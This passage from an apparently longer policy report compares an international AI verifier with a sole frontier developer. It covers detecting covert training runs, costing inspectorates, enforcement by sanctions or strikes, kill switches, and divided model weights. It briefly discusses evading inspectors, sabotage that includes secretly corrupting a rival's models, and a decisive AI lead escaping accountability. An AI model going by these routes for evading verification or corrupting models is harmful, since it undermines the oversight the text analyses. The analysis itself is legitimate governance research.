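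Inspectors using sensors in declared data centres would struggle as well. If they could not account for 1% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, that 1% would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

The larger run would be much easier for inspectors to detect. A single site using 120 megawatts would be conspicuous, and 100,000 chips would leave a clear gap in the registry. Splitting the run among 20 sites would reduce each site's power use to about 6 megawatts, but the builders would need more staff and suppliers, who might talk. The inspectors would also have more than nine months to act. They could tolerate a 1% error in measuring a large data centre's work, since the work missed over a month would be only a thousandth of the limit.

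Forethought's higher limit makes detection easier, but it would also let anyone lawfully train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's limit. Drafters therefore need either a very thorough chip registry to enforce a low threshold or confidence that models below a high threshold are safe. This applies to both mandates, and it probably affects the cost of verification more than the choice between the mandates.

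### Whether a large lead makes covert projects harmless

A defender of the monopoly could reply that the monopoly need not find every small project. Forethought wants its project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. If the developer trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and a covert project manages 10²⁴, the covert model will probably be much weaker. Better training methods would not necessarily close the gap, because a developer that learns of them can also use them, and on more chips. Baker and colleagues offer some support for this view. They doubt that anyone can prevent violations of a fixed limit forever, and suggest that verification should give states time to prepare defences with the newest systems before others catch up.

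The developer's lead is a good reason not to search for the smallest clusters, such as those with eight chips. But the developer can rely on that lead only if it knows that any covert projects are small, and it can't know that without a system of inspections that would have found a large one.

A model can be dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. If it can help someone design a dangerous virus, for example, people remain at risk unless somebody has used the better model to prepare a vaccine or another defence. The compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, so a lead protects people only if defences arrive before weaker projects develop dangerous abilities.

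Theft could erase the lead. A covert project that stole the developer's weights would need only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than training it requires. If that model could do AI research, the project might also need very few human experts, who are among the people most likely to expose it. The developer's security would then matter more than searching for large training runs.

The argument supports licensing as much as a monopoly, since licensed companies with large clusters would be just as far ahead of a covert project with 1,000 chips. But it counts against a total ban, because if nobody may lawfully improve on existing models, a small covert project could eventually overtake everyone else. A verifier that enforces a ban therefore has the strongest need to find small projects. It would need either very good detection or a ban short enough that they could not catch up.

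## Staff, money and computing power under each mandate

Both mandates need inspectors. A sole developer also needs data centres and researchers on the scale of the leading AI companies, and these would take up most of its budget. The estimates below count one euro as one dollar, as the IAEA does in its budget.

### What existing inspectorates cost

The IAEA's safeguards department is the closest existing model for a verifier. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of the agency's operating budget. The department had 873 staff in 2021, according to the IAEA, and the agency's *Safeguards* puts the core group of inspectors who regularly travel to sites at about 275. The IAEA reports that inspectors carried out more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 sites in 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition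 of Chemical Weapons, which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, is smaller, with roughly 500 staff and €80–90 million a year.

In the IAEA's plan for 2026, less than half of this money, €68.6 million, goes to the three divisions that inspect states. Slightly more, €70.1 million, goes to instruments, laboratories, computer systems and the analysis of information. Most of the rest goes to planning, management and shared services. A drafter would therefore have to budget for these costs as well as for inspectors.

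Even these modest sums are hard to raise. The department says it needs €223.7 million for 2026, of which €51.3 million is not funded in the regular budget. Member states also refused the whole agency a 3.8% annual increase for inflation, which would have been worth €51 million over two years. G-77 and China's *Statement during the Informal Meeting of the Programme and Budget Committee* (2026) notes that the draft update for 2027 keeps this freeze. Some members also pay late. The EU has expressed strong concern that €124.2 million of the 2025 contributions, nearly a third, was still outstanding.

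A frozen budget would hurt an AI verifier more than a nuclear one, because the number of chips it has to track would probably grow much faster than the number of nuclear plants. It might also depend heavily on money from the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to inspect. If either paid late, inspections could stop without any country renouncing the treaty.

Voluntary gifts would not solve this problem. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for inspections but that new methods and equipment depend heavily on outside support. The agency's safeguards department is now considering a fund that could take contributions from private companies, but the richest donors to a similar fund for an AI verifier would be the companies it inspects.

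A compulsory levy on new data centres would be safer. In January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, and the Stargate Project, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, announced $100 billion for American data centres. A 1% levy on those two plans would have raised $1.8 billion, about ten times what the IAEA spends on verification. But the verifier's income would fall whenever it slowed construction, so it would need a reserve or a guaranteed minimum contribution from its members.

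### The specialists a verifier needs

IAEA inspectors are typically engineers, chemists and physicists who have already worked with nuclear fuel, and the IAEA gives them about four months of training at the start. A verifier for AI could recruit in the same way from the industry it inspects. It would need:

- engineers who know chips, networks and the power systems of data centres, to check the hardware and read the sensors;
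- security specialists, to find out whether someone has tampered with a device or faked its records;
- machine-learning researchers, to read training code and test models;
- analysts of trade records and satellite images, and interviewers who speak the local languages.

The machine-learning researchers would be the hardest to hire, since AI companies pay them far more than international organisations usually pay anyone. The IAEA already spends 74% of its operating budget on staff, and its Director General has capped that share at 75%. A treaty that tied an AI verifier to ordinary international salaries would probably leave it with too few people who could tell whether an unfamiliar training method was harmless. Governments and universities could lend it researchers for a few years at a time, but those who expected to return to a national laboratory might not be impartial.

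### Whether a verifier needs its own compute

A verifier has to run some frontier models, though it doesn't have to train them. It may want to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or repeat parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If it does this on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to watch the tests or substitute a different model. If it uses its own machines, a copy of the model weights must leave the developer's building, and someone could steal it in transit. A reasonable compromise is a locked room inside the data centre, with computers that both sides have examined and only the verifier can operate.

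Inspectors may need to repeat only a very small part of a declared training run. If 1% of the run's segments are false, inspectors who repeat 300 segments chosen at random have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), however long the run was. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to recognise a false result, which is a problem of method more than of computing power.

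A total ban would further reduce the verifier's need for computing power, because there would be no new frontier models to test. The verifier would still want enough chips to study existing models and to learn how much less compute it takes to train a dangerous model as training methods improve.

### A verifier for 100 data centres

Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. It expects the first verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later devices to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Nobody has yet built such a system at scale, so these figures are better for judging orders of magnitude than for setting a budget.

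Suppose a verifier keeps two inspectors on duty at all hours in each of 100 large data centres. Each site then needs 17,520 hours of inspector time a year. If an inspector spends 1,600 hours a year on shift, after leave and training, each site needs 11 inspectors and the whole system needs 1,100.

Inspectors also need colleagues at headquarters and in laboratories. The IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector* counts around 280 inspectors in 2021, so the safeguards department had about 3.1 staff for every inspector, counting the inspectors. At the same ratio, the AI verifier would have about 3,400 staff. The department had €170 million in 2021, including €23 million outside the regular budget, or about €195,000 per staff member, including all other expenses. This estimate doubles that to $400,000 because AI specialists are expensive.

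The remaining assumptions are that the verifier spends $5 billion on verification hardware and buys 10,000 chips for tests, or 100 for each site. Each chip costs $30,000, and the building, network and power supply cost another $30,000 per chip. The verifier spreads both purchases over five years.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,400 people at $400,000 | $1.36 billion |
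| Verification hardware | $5 billion over five years | $1 billion |
| Chips for tests | 10,000 at $60,000, over five years | $0.12 billion |
| Total | | About $2.5 billion |

This is about 15 times what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Most of the difference comes from keeping resident inspectors on site. With three shifts a day, they would work 219,000 shifts a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023.

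Periodic visits would take far less staff time. The IAEA says that checking the complete inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days, and it checks most facilities this way once a year. If each data centre needed 10 inspectors for 14 days a year, 100 data centres would require 14,000 inspector-days, almost exactly the number the IAEA uses now. Inspectors could confirm that no chips were missing, but they would not detect a forbidden run that started and finished between visits.

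Instruments could fill part of that gap. In 2021 the IAEA maintained 1,378 cameras and monitored 148 facilities remotely. If equivalent devices for AI worked well, one inspector per site might be enough, which would halve the staff estimate. It therefore seems sensible to start with resident inspectors at the sites that could complete a forbidden run quickly and to withdraw some as the instruments prove reliable. The chemical weapons inspectorate set a precedent for the first stage by keeping inspectors at plants that destroyed chemical weapons for as long as the plants operated.

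The budget leaves out the search for undeclared data centres, for which the verifier would rely partly on national intelligence services. Those services cost far more than the verifier, but states already pay for them.

### Why CERN is too small a model

CERN, a huge laboratory by the standards of particle physics, employs about 2,700 people and spends around 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Microsoft planned to spend roughly 50 times as much on infrastructure in 2025, and the industry's spending has risen steeply since then. CERN keeps its payroll small by hosting more than 10,000 visiting researchers, whose universities and institutes pay them. A sole developer could hardly host so many outside researchers if it had to guard its model weights.

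Proposals named after CERN tend to have larger budgets than CERN. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, or €10–12 billion a year. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licences and renting out compute. The laboratory would be one of many developers, so this is roughly the cost of taking part in AI development rather than leading it.

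Petropoulos and colleagues warn against assuming that whoever spends most will win. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with comparatively little money, and argue that progress had come to depend less on imitating ever more human data and more on further training and on the computing used when a model answers. This is a fair argument for entering the field with a smaller budget. It helps a sole developer less, because a sole developer is meant to stay ahead of everyone, including richer companies that can adopt the same methods.

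### A developer with a one-gigawatt data centre

A sole developer would need to spend about $50 billion to match the largest AI data centre now running, which draws roughly one gigawatt. This estimate assumes Nvidia H100s, although newer chips do more work for each dollar. At 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, one gigawatt powers about 833,000 of them, which cost $25 billion at $30,000 each. The buildings, network and power supply are again assumed to cost as much as the chips.

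The developer writes off this sum over five years, which is probably too fast for the buildings but may be too slow for the chips. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The developer has 2,000 staff at $1 million each, while the whole IAEA has about 2,500, according to Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*.

The table also covers the larger training runs that Forethought wants, on the assumption that the developer builds three or ten times as much capacity for them and keeps the same staff.

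| | One gigawatt | Three times as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 833,000 | 2.5 million | 8.3 million |
| Cost of construction | $50 billion | $150 billion | $500 billion |
| Construction, per year | $10 billion | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Electricity, per year | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Staff, per year | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total per year | About $13 billion | About $35 billion | About $111 billion |

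The smallest version of the sole developer costs about five times as much per year as a verifier covering 100 data centres, and the largest costs about 45 times as much. Both comparisons slightly understate the developer's cost because they leave out the inspectors who protect its monopoly. With the same inspectorate as the verifier, the smallest version costs $15.5 billion a year.

The bill could be much higher by the time a treaty is in force. Forethought projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It wants to start fairly soon because it thinks investing $1 trillion in a single project, let alone $10 trillion, might be politically difficult. The projection presumably includes the cost of the machines, not just the time they spend on one run. At the speed assumed earlier for chips in a large run, the one-gigawatt data centre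 would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 35 days, and that share of its five-year life costs only about $1 billion.

The last calculation also suggests that a developer can save money by letting a run continue ten times longer instead of using ten times as much hardware. The one-gigawatt data centre would finish a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in a little under a year. A company with competitors can't wait that long, but a monopoly could if everyone respected it. But a developer with a weaker monopoly has to spend more. Forethought's coalition needs the extra capacity mainly because countries outside it may go on building.

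The founding members of Intelsat for AGI would invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. If these nine alone had to finance a $150 billion data centre, the United States would pay about $116 billion and the others an average of $4.2 billion each, more than twice CERN's annual budget. Smaller founders such as New Zealand would presumably pay less than the average, but the proposal doesn't divide the 15% among the eight.

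Much of the sole developer's spending would not be new, however. Companies already pay for frontier data centres, and a monopoly would redirect money they could no longer spend on them. The developer would also have a product to sell, so its investors might get their money back. A verifier will always cost its members money, even if it costs far less. The developer's income would depend on what it decided to release, and relying on that income would give it a reason to release models sooner.

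### Starting small

The two bodies also differ in how they can begin. An AI verifier could start as modestly as the IAEA, which opened in 1957 in a grand hotel in Vienna. Di Sario repeats the legend that its laboratories operated in a basement kitchen and that people reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. At 11 inspectors per site, an AI verifier would need 110 inspectors to cover ten data centres, and it could learn from those sites before hiring the rest of its inspectors.

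A verifier can build its skills and equipment gradually, but a ban that relies on it becomes credible only when the verifier covers nearly all the large sites. While 90 sites remain uncovered, the verifier should not promise much, because a cheat could use one of them.

A sole developer has less room to start small and grow. If it begins with a small laboratory and the ban on others takes effect immediately, the world's best systems will be those that companies have already built, and the developer won't be able to improve on them for years. If the ban starts only after the developer has caught up, the companies will keep moving ahead. Building a one-gigawatt site takes years in any case. Forethought suggests that governments could shorten the wait by promising to buy large numbers of chips, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental and zoning rules. The alternative is to take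 over the companies that already have the machines and staff.

MAGIC's plan is a partial exception, because it would begin with modest systems. The 1,000 chips needed for a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost only $30 million, so a consortium studying only small models could start with a budget well below CERN's. This works only while the ban holds everywhere, because the consortium would have no technical lead to fall back on. In its first years it would be a research institute protected by a verifier, and the verifier would bear nearly all the cost and difficulty.

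### Contracting out the development

Forethought's plan would contract development out to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the project could start without recruiting 2,000 researchers or persuading them to move. It would need a board with a secretariat, people to manage the contracts and security, and inspectors at its data centres. Even with a site in each of the nine founding countries, keeping two inspectors on duty at each site at all hours would take only 99 people. A sole developer could therefore have fewer staff than the verifier for 100 data centres.

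Using a contractor is a good answer to the objection that no international organisation could hire enough AI researchers. It does little to reduce the cost, since the project still pays for the chips, the electricity and the contractor's staff, and the contractor will want a profit.

Hiring a contractor also doesn't remove the need for expertise. Officials who can't follow a training run have to accept the contractor's word that it is safe, and the contractor would know far more about the system than the governments that own it. The project would need its own machine-learning researchers to check the work, much as a verifier does. Petropoulos and colleagues would also use in-house teams, alongside outside grants, because they consider close in-house collaboration essential for security and for bringing new ideas together quickly.

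The location of the chips limits how much contracting can save. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but Forethought wants half of the project's compute to be elsewhere. In a one-gigawatt project, the other eight founding countries would have to host 500 megawatts, or about 62 megawatts each if shared equally. An American contractor could supply its researchers and methods on the first day, but unless it already had enough capacity in those countries, the project would have to wait for new sites or begin with nearly all its machines under one government's control.

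## Enforcement by member states or by the body's own technical lead

Inspectors may prove that a government is conducting a forbidden training run and still be unable to stop it. Under a verifier mandate, other states have to apply the pressure by withholding chips and trade, imposing sanctions, sabotaging the project or, at the extreme, bombing the data centre. A sole developer can ask the same states for help, but it may also have better AI than anyone else, which it could use to look for covert projects, defend people against them and offer countries things they can't get elsewhere.

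### From sanctions to air strikes

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a state with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence should normally begin with trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail or there is no time for them, the state may take what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions: cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, or military strikes on its hardware. The target may be a member of the treaty, a non-member or a private group.

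An attack must be a last resort. It must also be proportionate and limited to stopping the project, so the attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack.

A single government could therefore decide, on its own evidence, to bomb another country's data centre, and the council might judge the decision only after the data centre had been destroyed. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also block an adverse finding, because the council works by consensus. A nuclear power whose data centre had been destroyed might break its promise not to retaliate. The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article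 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns the response to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

Similar treaties often leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can limit how states use force. However, some governments may refuse to sign a treaty that lists the conditions under which they could be bombed.

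The closest precedents are attacks on Iran and Iraq. The cyberweapon Stuxnet, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States did the same nine days later. After Iraq failed to comply with UN weapons inspections, a bombing campaign in 1998 aimed to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence of what anyone would dare to do to the United States or China.

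Sanctions can work, but slowly. Wasil recounts that they brought Iran to negotiate over its nuclear programme, but the agreement took effect only in 2016, more than a decade after whistle-blowers had exposed the programme. A large cluster can complete a forbidden training run in days. Sanctions may deter a government from starting a run or punish it afterwards, but they can't stop a run in progress. Export controls on chips act earlier, by keeping a state from assembling the cluster, but they don't affect chips it already has.

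### Benefits for countries in good standing

Forethought relies more on rewards. A country keeps its access to models, trade and profits only while it respects Intelsat for AGI's limit on training. Forethought particularly wants these rewards to matter to countries that could steal the model weights or might cut corners on safety to compete. The draft treaty also promises countries in good standing a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", but doesn't specify what these are. The coalition would ask chip producers outside it to promise not to supply any country that had lost its good standing.

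The harm from exclusion depends on a country's alternatives. A country with no AI industry would lose a great deal, while one whose own models were eight months behind the coalition's would lose roughly eight months of progress, plus its trade with the coalition. The rule is therefore weakest against the few states that could break the monopoly.

The rule also withdraws all benefits at once, after which a country has no further reason to hold back. A drafter should therefore provide for withdrawing benefits in steps and restoring them once inspectors confirm that the country has stopped. Friends of the United States might escape the penalty altogether, since the American vote alone can block a finding that a country has lost its standing.

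### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold one another back without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would avoid projects that might give it a decisive advantage because it would expect rivals to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that such a stand-off may arise by default, since a government may fear that a rival will win the race or lose control of its AI.

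Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside those centres. A verifier could help with the last of these. Its reports would show who had crossed an agreed line and make an attack on a harmless project less likely.

However, destroying chips delays a country less than one might expect. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it but spares the factories. Over the next year the country would receive as many new chips as it had before the attack, so it would make up the loss in about 11 months. If its leading developer had been using a tenth of the chips, the government could give that developer all the surviving ones, leaving it with as many as before.

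The effects of an attack on the chip industry would last much longer. Scher and colleagues think that a country starting with neither chips nor a supply chain might take a decade or more to build what it needed. But the most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, so the attack would harm people who had broken no rule. Poisoning a model is less violent, but it could leave the rival with an AI that behaves unpredictably, which would be a bad outcome for a saboteur who mainly feared loss of control.

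### Plan A's hostage data centres

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, tries to make destruction less deadly. In it, the American and Chinese governments keep building data centres while they delay superintelligence. If the deal broke down, both would resume the race with far more chips than they had when they signed it.

The deal could easily break down. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, illustrates the danger in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He says a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. He therefore wants each government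 to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

One method is a kill switch in every new chip. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's machines without hurting anybody.

The cruder method is to build data centres where the other side can easily reach them. The United States would put its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each could send troops to take the other's machines, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before the troops arrived. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles aimed at northern Virginia, just outside Washington. He suggests using both methods, because politicians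 may suspect that someone can cheat a technical switch.

Pressing the button would be ruinous for both sides, because the victim would destroy the other's chips in return. Kokotajlo wants it to be this destructive so that a government would press it to prevent its own disempowerment but never over a tariff. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. For example, if a Chinese company developed a way for AI to learn on the job that undermined existing safety techniques, the United States might object strongly but be unwilling to wreck two economies over it. It would have to bargain instead, threatening tariffs or export controls.

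*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. Each government would give its rival power over its economy without knowing how the two would resolve a disagreement short of destruction. The rival might also use the switch for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' chips would leave China relatively stronger.

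The critique also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a launch. Warning of a dangerous AI project would instead come from experts who disagree with one another. Plan A replied that openness about research combined with mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and that a better procedure would be welcome. Both points seem fair, but a government would probably want that procedure before signing.

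The opposite failure is that nobody uses the switches when they should. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose objection comes up in the 80,000 Hours interview, points out that a government can save its own economy by letting a violation pass. Kokotajlo concedes that this could happen. An American company might argue plausibly that it could build superintelligence safely, and other governments might think the risk too small to justify economic ruin. If the company was wrong, the switches would not have helped. Kokotajlo answers that the world would at least have had several years to examine such arguments, and that governments would still act if they expected the United States to conquer them.

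Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats host countries such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo accepts that a host could destroy the chips on its soil, and expects many countries to want that power. It would make them willing hosts, but each additional government with that power increases the risk that one will use it for the wrong reason.

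Davidson would instead stop the construction of new data centres and let software improve. If the deal collapsed, each country would have to build before it could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but prefers his own version, because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. A drafter who doubts that anyone would press the button should probably prefer Davidson's version, because it does not require a government to sacrifice its economy in a crisis.

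### What a capability lead can enforce

A sole developer may have some means of enforcement that don't depend on another government's decision. Its models could search satellite images and trade records for signs of a covert project. They could find weaknesses in hospital and power company software before someone else's model exploited them, or help design vaccines. They could also yield products that other countries want, which would make exclusion painful. A verifier could borrow such models from the companies it licenses, but those companies would hold the technical lead and could take the models back.

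Better detection produces evidence, better defence limits the harm, and attractive goods give a government a reason to comply, but none of these would necessarily stop a determined state. To shut down a data centre abroad against its owner's will, the developer would have to attack it, probably through its computers. A hostile state does the same under deterrence by sabotage, though the developer would have better tools.

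A lead in AI models is also different from a lead in power. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists many industries where China leads the United States, including batteries, industrial robots, quadcopters and electricity. A developer whose members had the best models but fewer factories might struggle to turn good designs into working defences.

### How large a lead must be

For defence, the lead has to be longer than the time it takes to develop and distribute a protection. About 11 months passed between the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020 and the approval of the first widely used vaccine, and most people waited much longer for a dose. At that pace, a developer with an eight-month lead would be too late to protect anyone from a virus that a covert project designed. Better AI might speed up the research, but it probably wouldn't speed up distribution as much.

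A difference in compute corresponds to a rough lead in time. Assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year, that a covert project learns of each improvement at once, and that its number of chips stays the same. If the developer trains with *r* times as much compute, the covert project will match the developer's current model after ln *r* ÷ ln 3 years.

The table applies this formula to the larger training runs that Forethought wants and to Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and the table assumes that a single covert project has the other 1.5%.

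| Developer's compute | Advantage over the covert project | Time until the covert project catches up with today's model |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's smaller increase | 3 times | 1 year |
| A tenth of the located chips | 6.6 times | 1.7 years |
| Forethought's larger increase | 10 times | 2.1 years |
| All the located chips | 66 times | 3.8 years |

The second row is more realistic than the last, because most chips will be busy serving customers. If the developer keeps improving its models, it stays ahead, but the covert project still gains each dangerous ability after the same delay, which is the time available for preparing a defence.

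*Introducing Plan A* gives a much longer estimate of more than a decade for a covert project with the hidden 1.5% to gain a decisive advantage. Both estimates can be right, because a decisive advantage is a more distant goal than matching a current model. The project would need less time if it obtained more chips or if someone published a much more efficient method.

Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a small share of the world's chips should also expect the large, lawful projects to get there in a few months. Fast progress therefore makes a lead in compute more valuable, but it also leaves less time to use that lead, because governments and factories don't speed up at the same rate as AI research.

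### The gap between closed and open models

The gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, might indicate how long a lead lasts. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so estimates of the American lead over China give a rough idea of the gap's size. *Is it Actually a Deal?* put that lead at perhaps eight months in 2026, close to the six months that Scher and colleagues had estimated a year earlier. By the formula above, eight months of better methods are equivalent to only about a doubling of compute.

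A secret state project could be much further behind than that. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American ones, because they can see which products succeed and train models on the output of American models. A sole developer that kept its methods secret and limited access to its models would give followers less to copy. A covert project would also have to hide its chips, while the makers of open-weight models can rent or buy theirs openly.

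The gap could equally be much smaller. A state's intelligence service might steal the developer's model weights and close it in a day. A project aimed only at building a cyberweapon could put all its effort into that ability and overtake a developer whose models were better at everything else.

The measure's worst fault is that it covers only published models. Anyone can test an open-weight model on the day it is released, but a covert project gives outsiders nothing to test, so a sole developer might keep relying on a lead it had already lost. For a drafter, the eight-month figure is useful mainly as a warning about how quickly well-funded followers catch up when nobody stops them.

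### When the host breaks the rules

A violation by the state that hosts the machines is the hardest to deal with. Half of the computing power in Intelsat for AGI would be in the United States, which could wait until the project had built AGI and then take over the data centres. Forethought proposes kill switches and divided weights to guard against this.

The leaders of every founding country would have access to the kill switches. These should work as in Plan A, where the chips stop unless valid codes keep arriving, because soldiers could defeat a switch that waits for a shutdown signal by cutting a cable. The treaty must also specify how many founders have to agree to a shutdown. If one is enough, New Zealand alone could halt a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a hacker would need to break into only the weakest of nine governments. If six must agree, the United States could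 prevent a shutdown by winning over three of its eight partners.

The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible". This is feasible for stored weights because secret sharing, a standard technique, can split an encryption key so that any six pieces restore it but five reveal nothing. If the American government seized the disks, it would still need five pieces besides its own to decrypt the weights.

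The protection is much weaker while the model is running. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a usable copy exists inside machines that the host controls. Tamper-resistant hardware would make that copy harder to extract. But American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the partners would have to trust that the US government had not arranged for a backdoor.

Kill switches and divided weights would therefore probably delay a host that controls the buildings, but not stop it. The delay helps only if the partners can act during it. If American engineers bypassed the switches in a one-gigawatt project, their half of the machines could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 70 days. If they had a stolen copy of the weights, they wouldn't need to train anything. The partners could stop supplying chipmaking equipment, but that might not harm the host for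 years, because the seized chips would keep working.

Putting all the machines outside the United States would restrain it more effectively. If they were in Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, it would have to invade an ally to seize them. But Forethought proposes putting half of them in the United States to make the project acceptable to Washington. The United States has least reason to accept the safeguard most likely to work, so its partners would have to secure it while the project still needed their chips and money. Forethought suggests that some countries might even threaten a purely American project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres, but thinks such threats would become believable only if governments expected AGI soon.

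A verifier has the considerable advantage of owning no frontier system that a host country could seize. Its hardest case is a violation by the United States or China inside that country's own data centres. Under the MIRI draft, the council could not condemn the violation, so the other power would have to either tolerate it or attack a nuclear-armed state.

### Whether anyone could restrain the enforcer

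A body that enforces its monopoly through its own technical lead might answer to nobody, and a larger lead would make it harder to stop as well as better at enforcement. Sanctions and air strikes need the consent of governments, which have parliaments, allies or at least rivals to consider. A developer with a large enough lead could decide alone that a country had broken the rules, on evidence from models that no outsider could check, and then disable that country's computers. The skills it needed to repair weaknesses in other people's software would also let it exploit those weaknesses.

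Defenders of the lead can reply that a body without force depends on the states it is supposed to restrain. Wasil gives the example of Syria, which was violating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2021. The convention's inspectorate suspended some of Syria's privileges, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and had a veto. Baruch had tried to rule out such protection in 1946. A verifier for AI would have the same problem with the United States and China, the two states it most needs to restrain.

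The reply identifies a weakness in the verifier, but it doesn't make the developer any more accountable. The verifier depends on its members, so it will probably be too lenient towards the strongest of them. A developer with a decisive technical lead could be unfair to all its members, and they would have no way to correct it. That looks worse than leniency, because governments that have tolerated a violation can still change their minds while they have some power left.

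A moderate lead would be safer if it were long enough to prepare defences but too small to disarm anyone. Nobody knows how to aim for that, since AI that speeds up AI research could turn a moderate lead into a decisive one within months. A treaty could still separate defence from attack. The developer would supply tools for detection and defence and share them with members as soon as they were ready, but any attack on a country's computers would need a vote of the member states. Members would need working kill switches to enforce that rule, and the treaty should require regular tests of them.

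## What happens to existing AI companies

A monopoly on frontier AI would outlaw the main business plan of some of the world's most valuable companies. The sole developer would also need those companies' trained models, data centres, patents and several thousand researchers. A treaty could turn the companies into contractors, merge them, buy them, or order them to stop developing frontier AI. The choice would affect many ordinary savers. In November 2026 Anthropic offered shares at a price that would value it at up to $1.4 trillion. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the company wanted to sell 15–20% of those shares to retail investors.

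### Contractors

If Intelsat for AGI hired Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the contractor might accept a modest fee in the hope of later getting the intellectual property and the right to sell products based on it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a two-thirds vote could transfer both to a private company. Forethought also expects companies to want the work because the project would pay for larger training runs than they could otherwise attempt.

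The draft gives the project ownership of whatever it develops but doesn't cover the models and methods a contractor brings, which presumably remain the company's property. The new system would probably depend on them, so the project should get a permanent licence to use them at the start. Otherwise, it would need the old contractor's consent to switch to a new one.

Companies that did not win a contract could still train models using up to 10²⁷ FLOP and buy non-voting shares in the project. Forethought proposes no compensation for their loss of frontier work.

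### A merger in stages

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" that companies and governments would join gradually. The companies would first design secure chips and data centres together, perhaps sharing guards and a power supply but keeping separate machines. They would then test one another's models and agree on a plan for safely building more capable ones. They would combine their computing power, engineers and secret training methods only after these steps.

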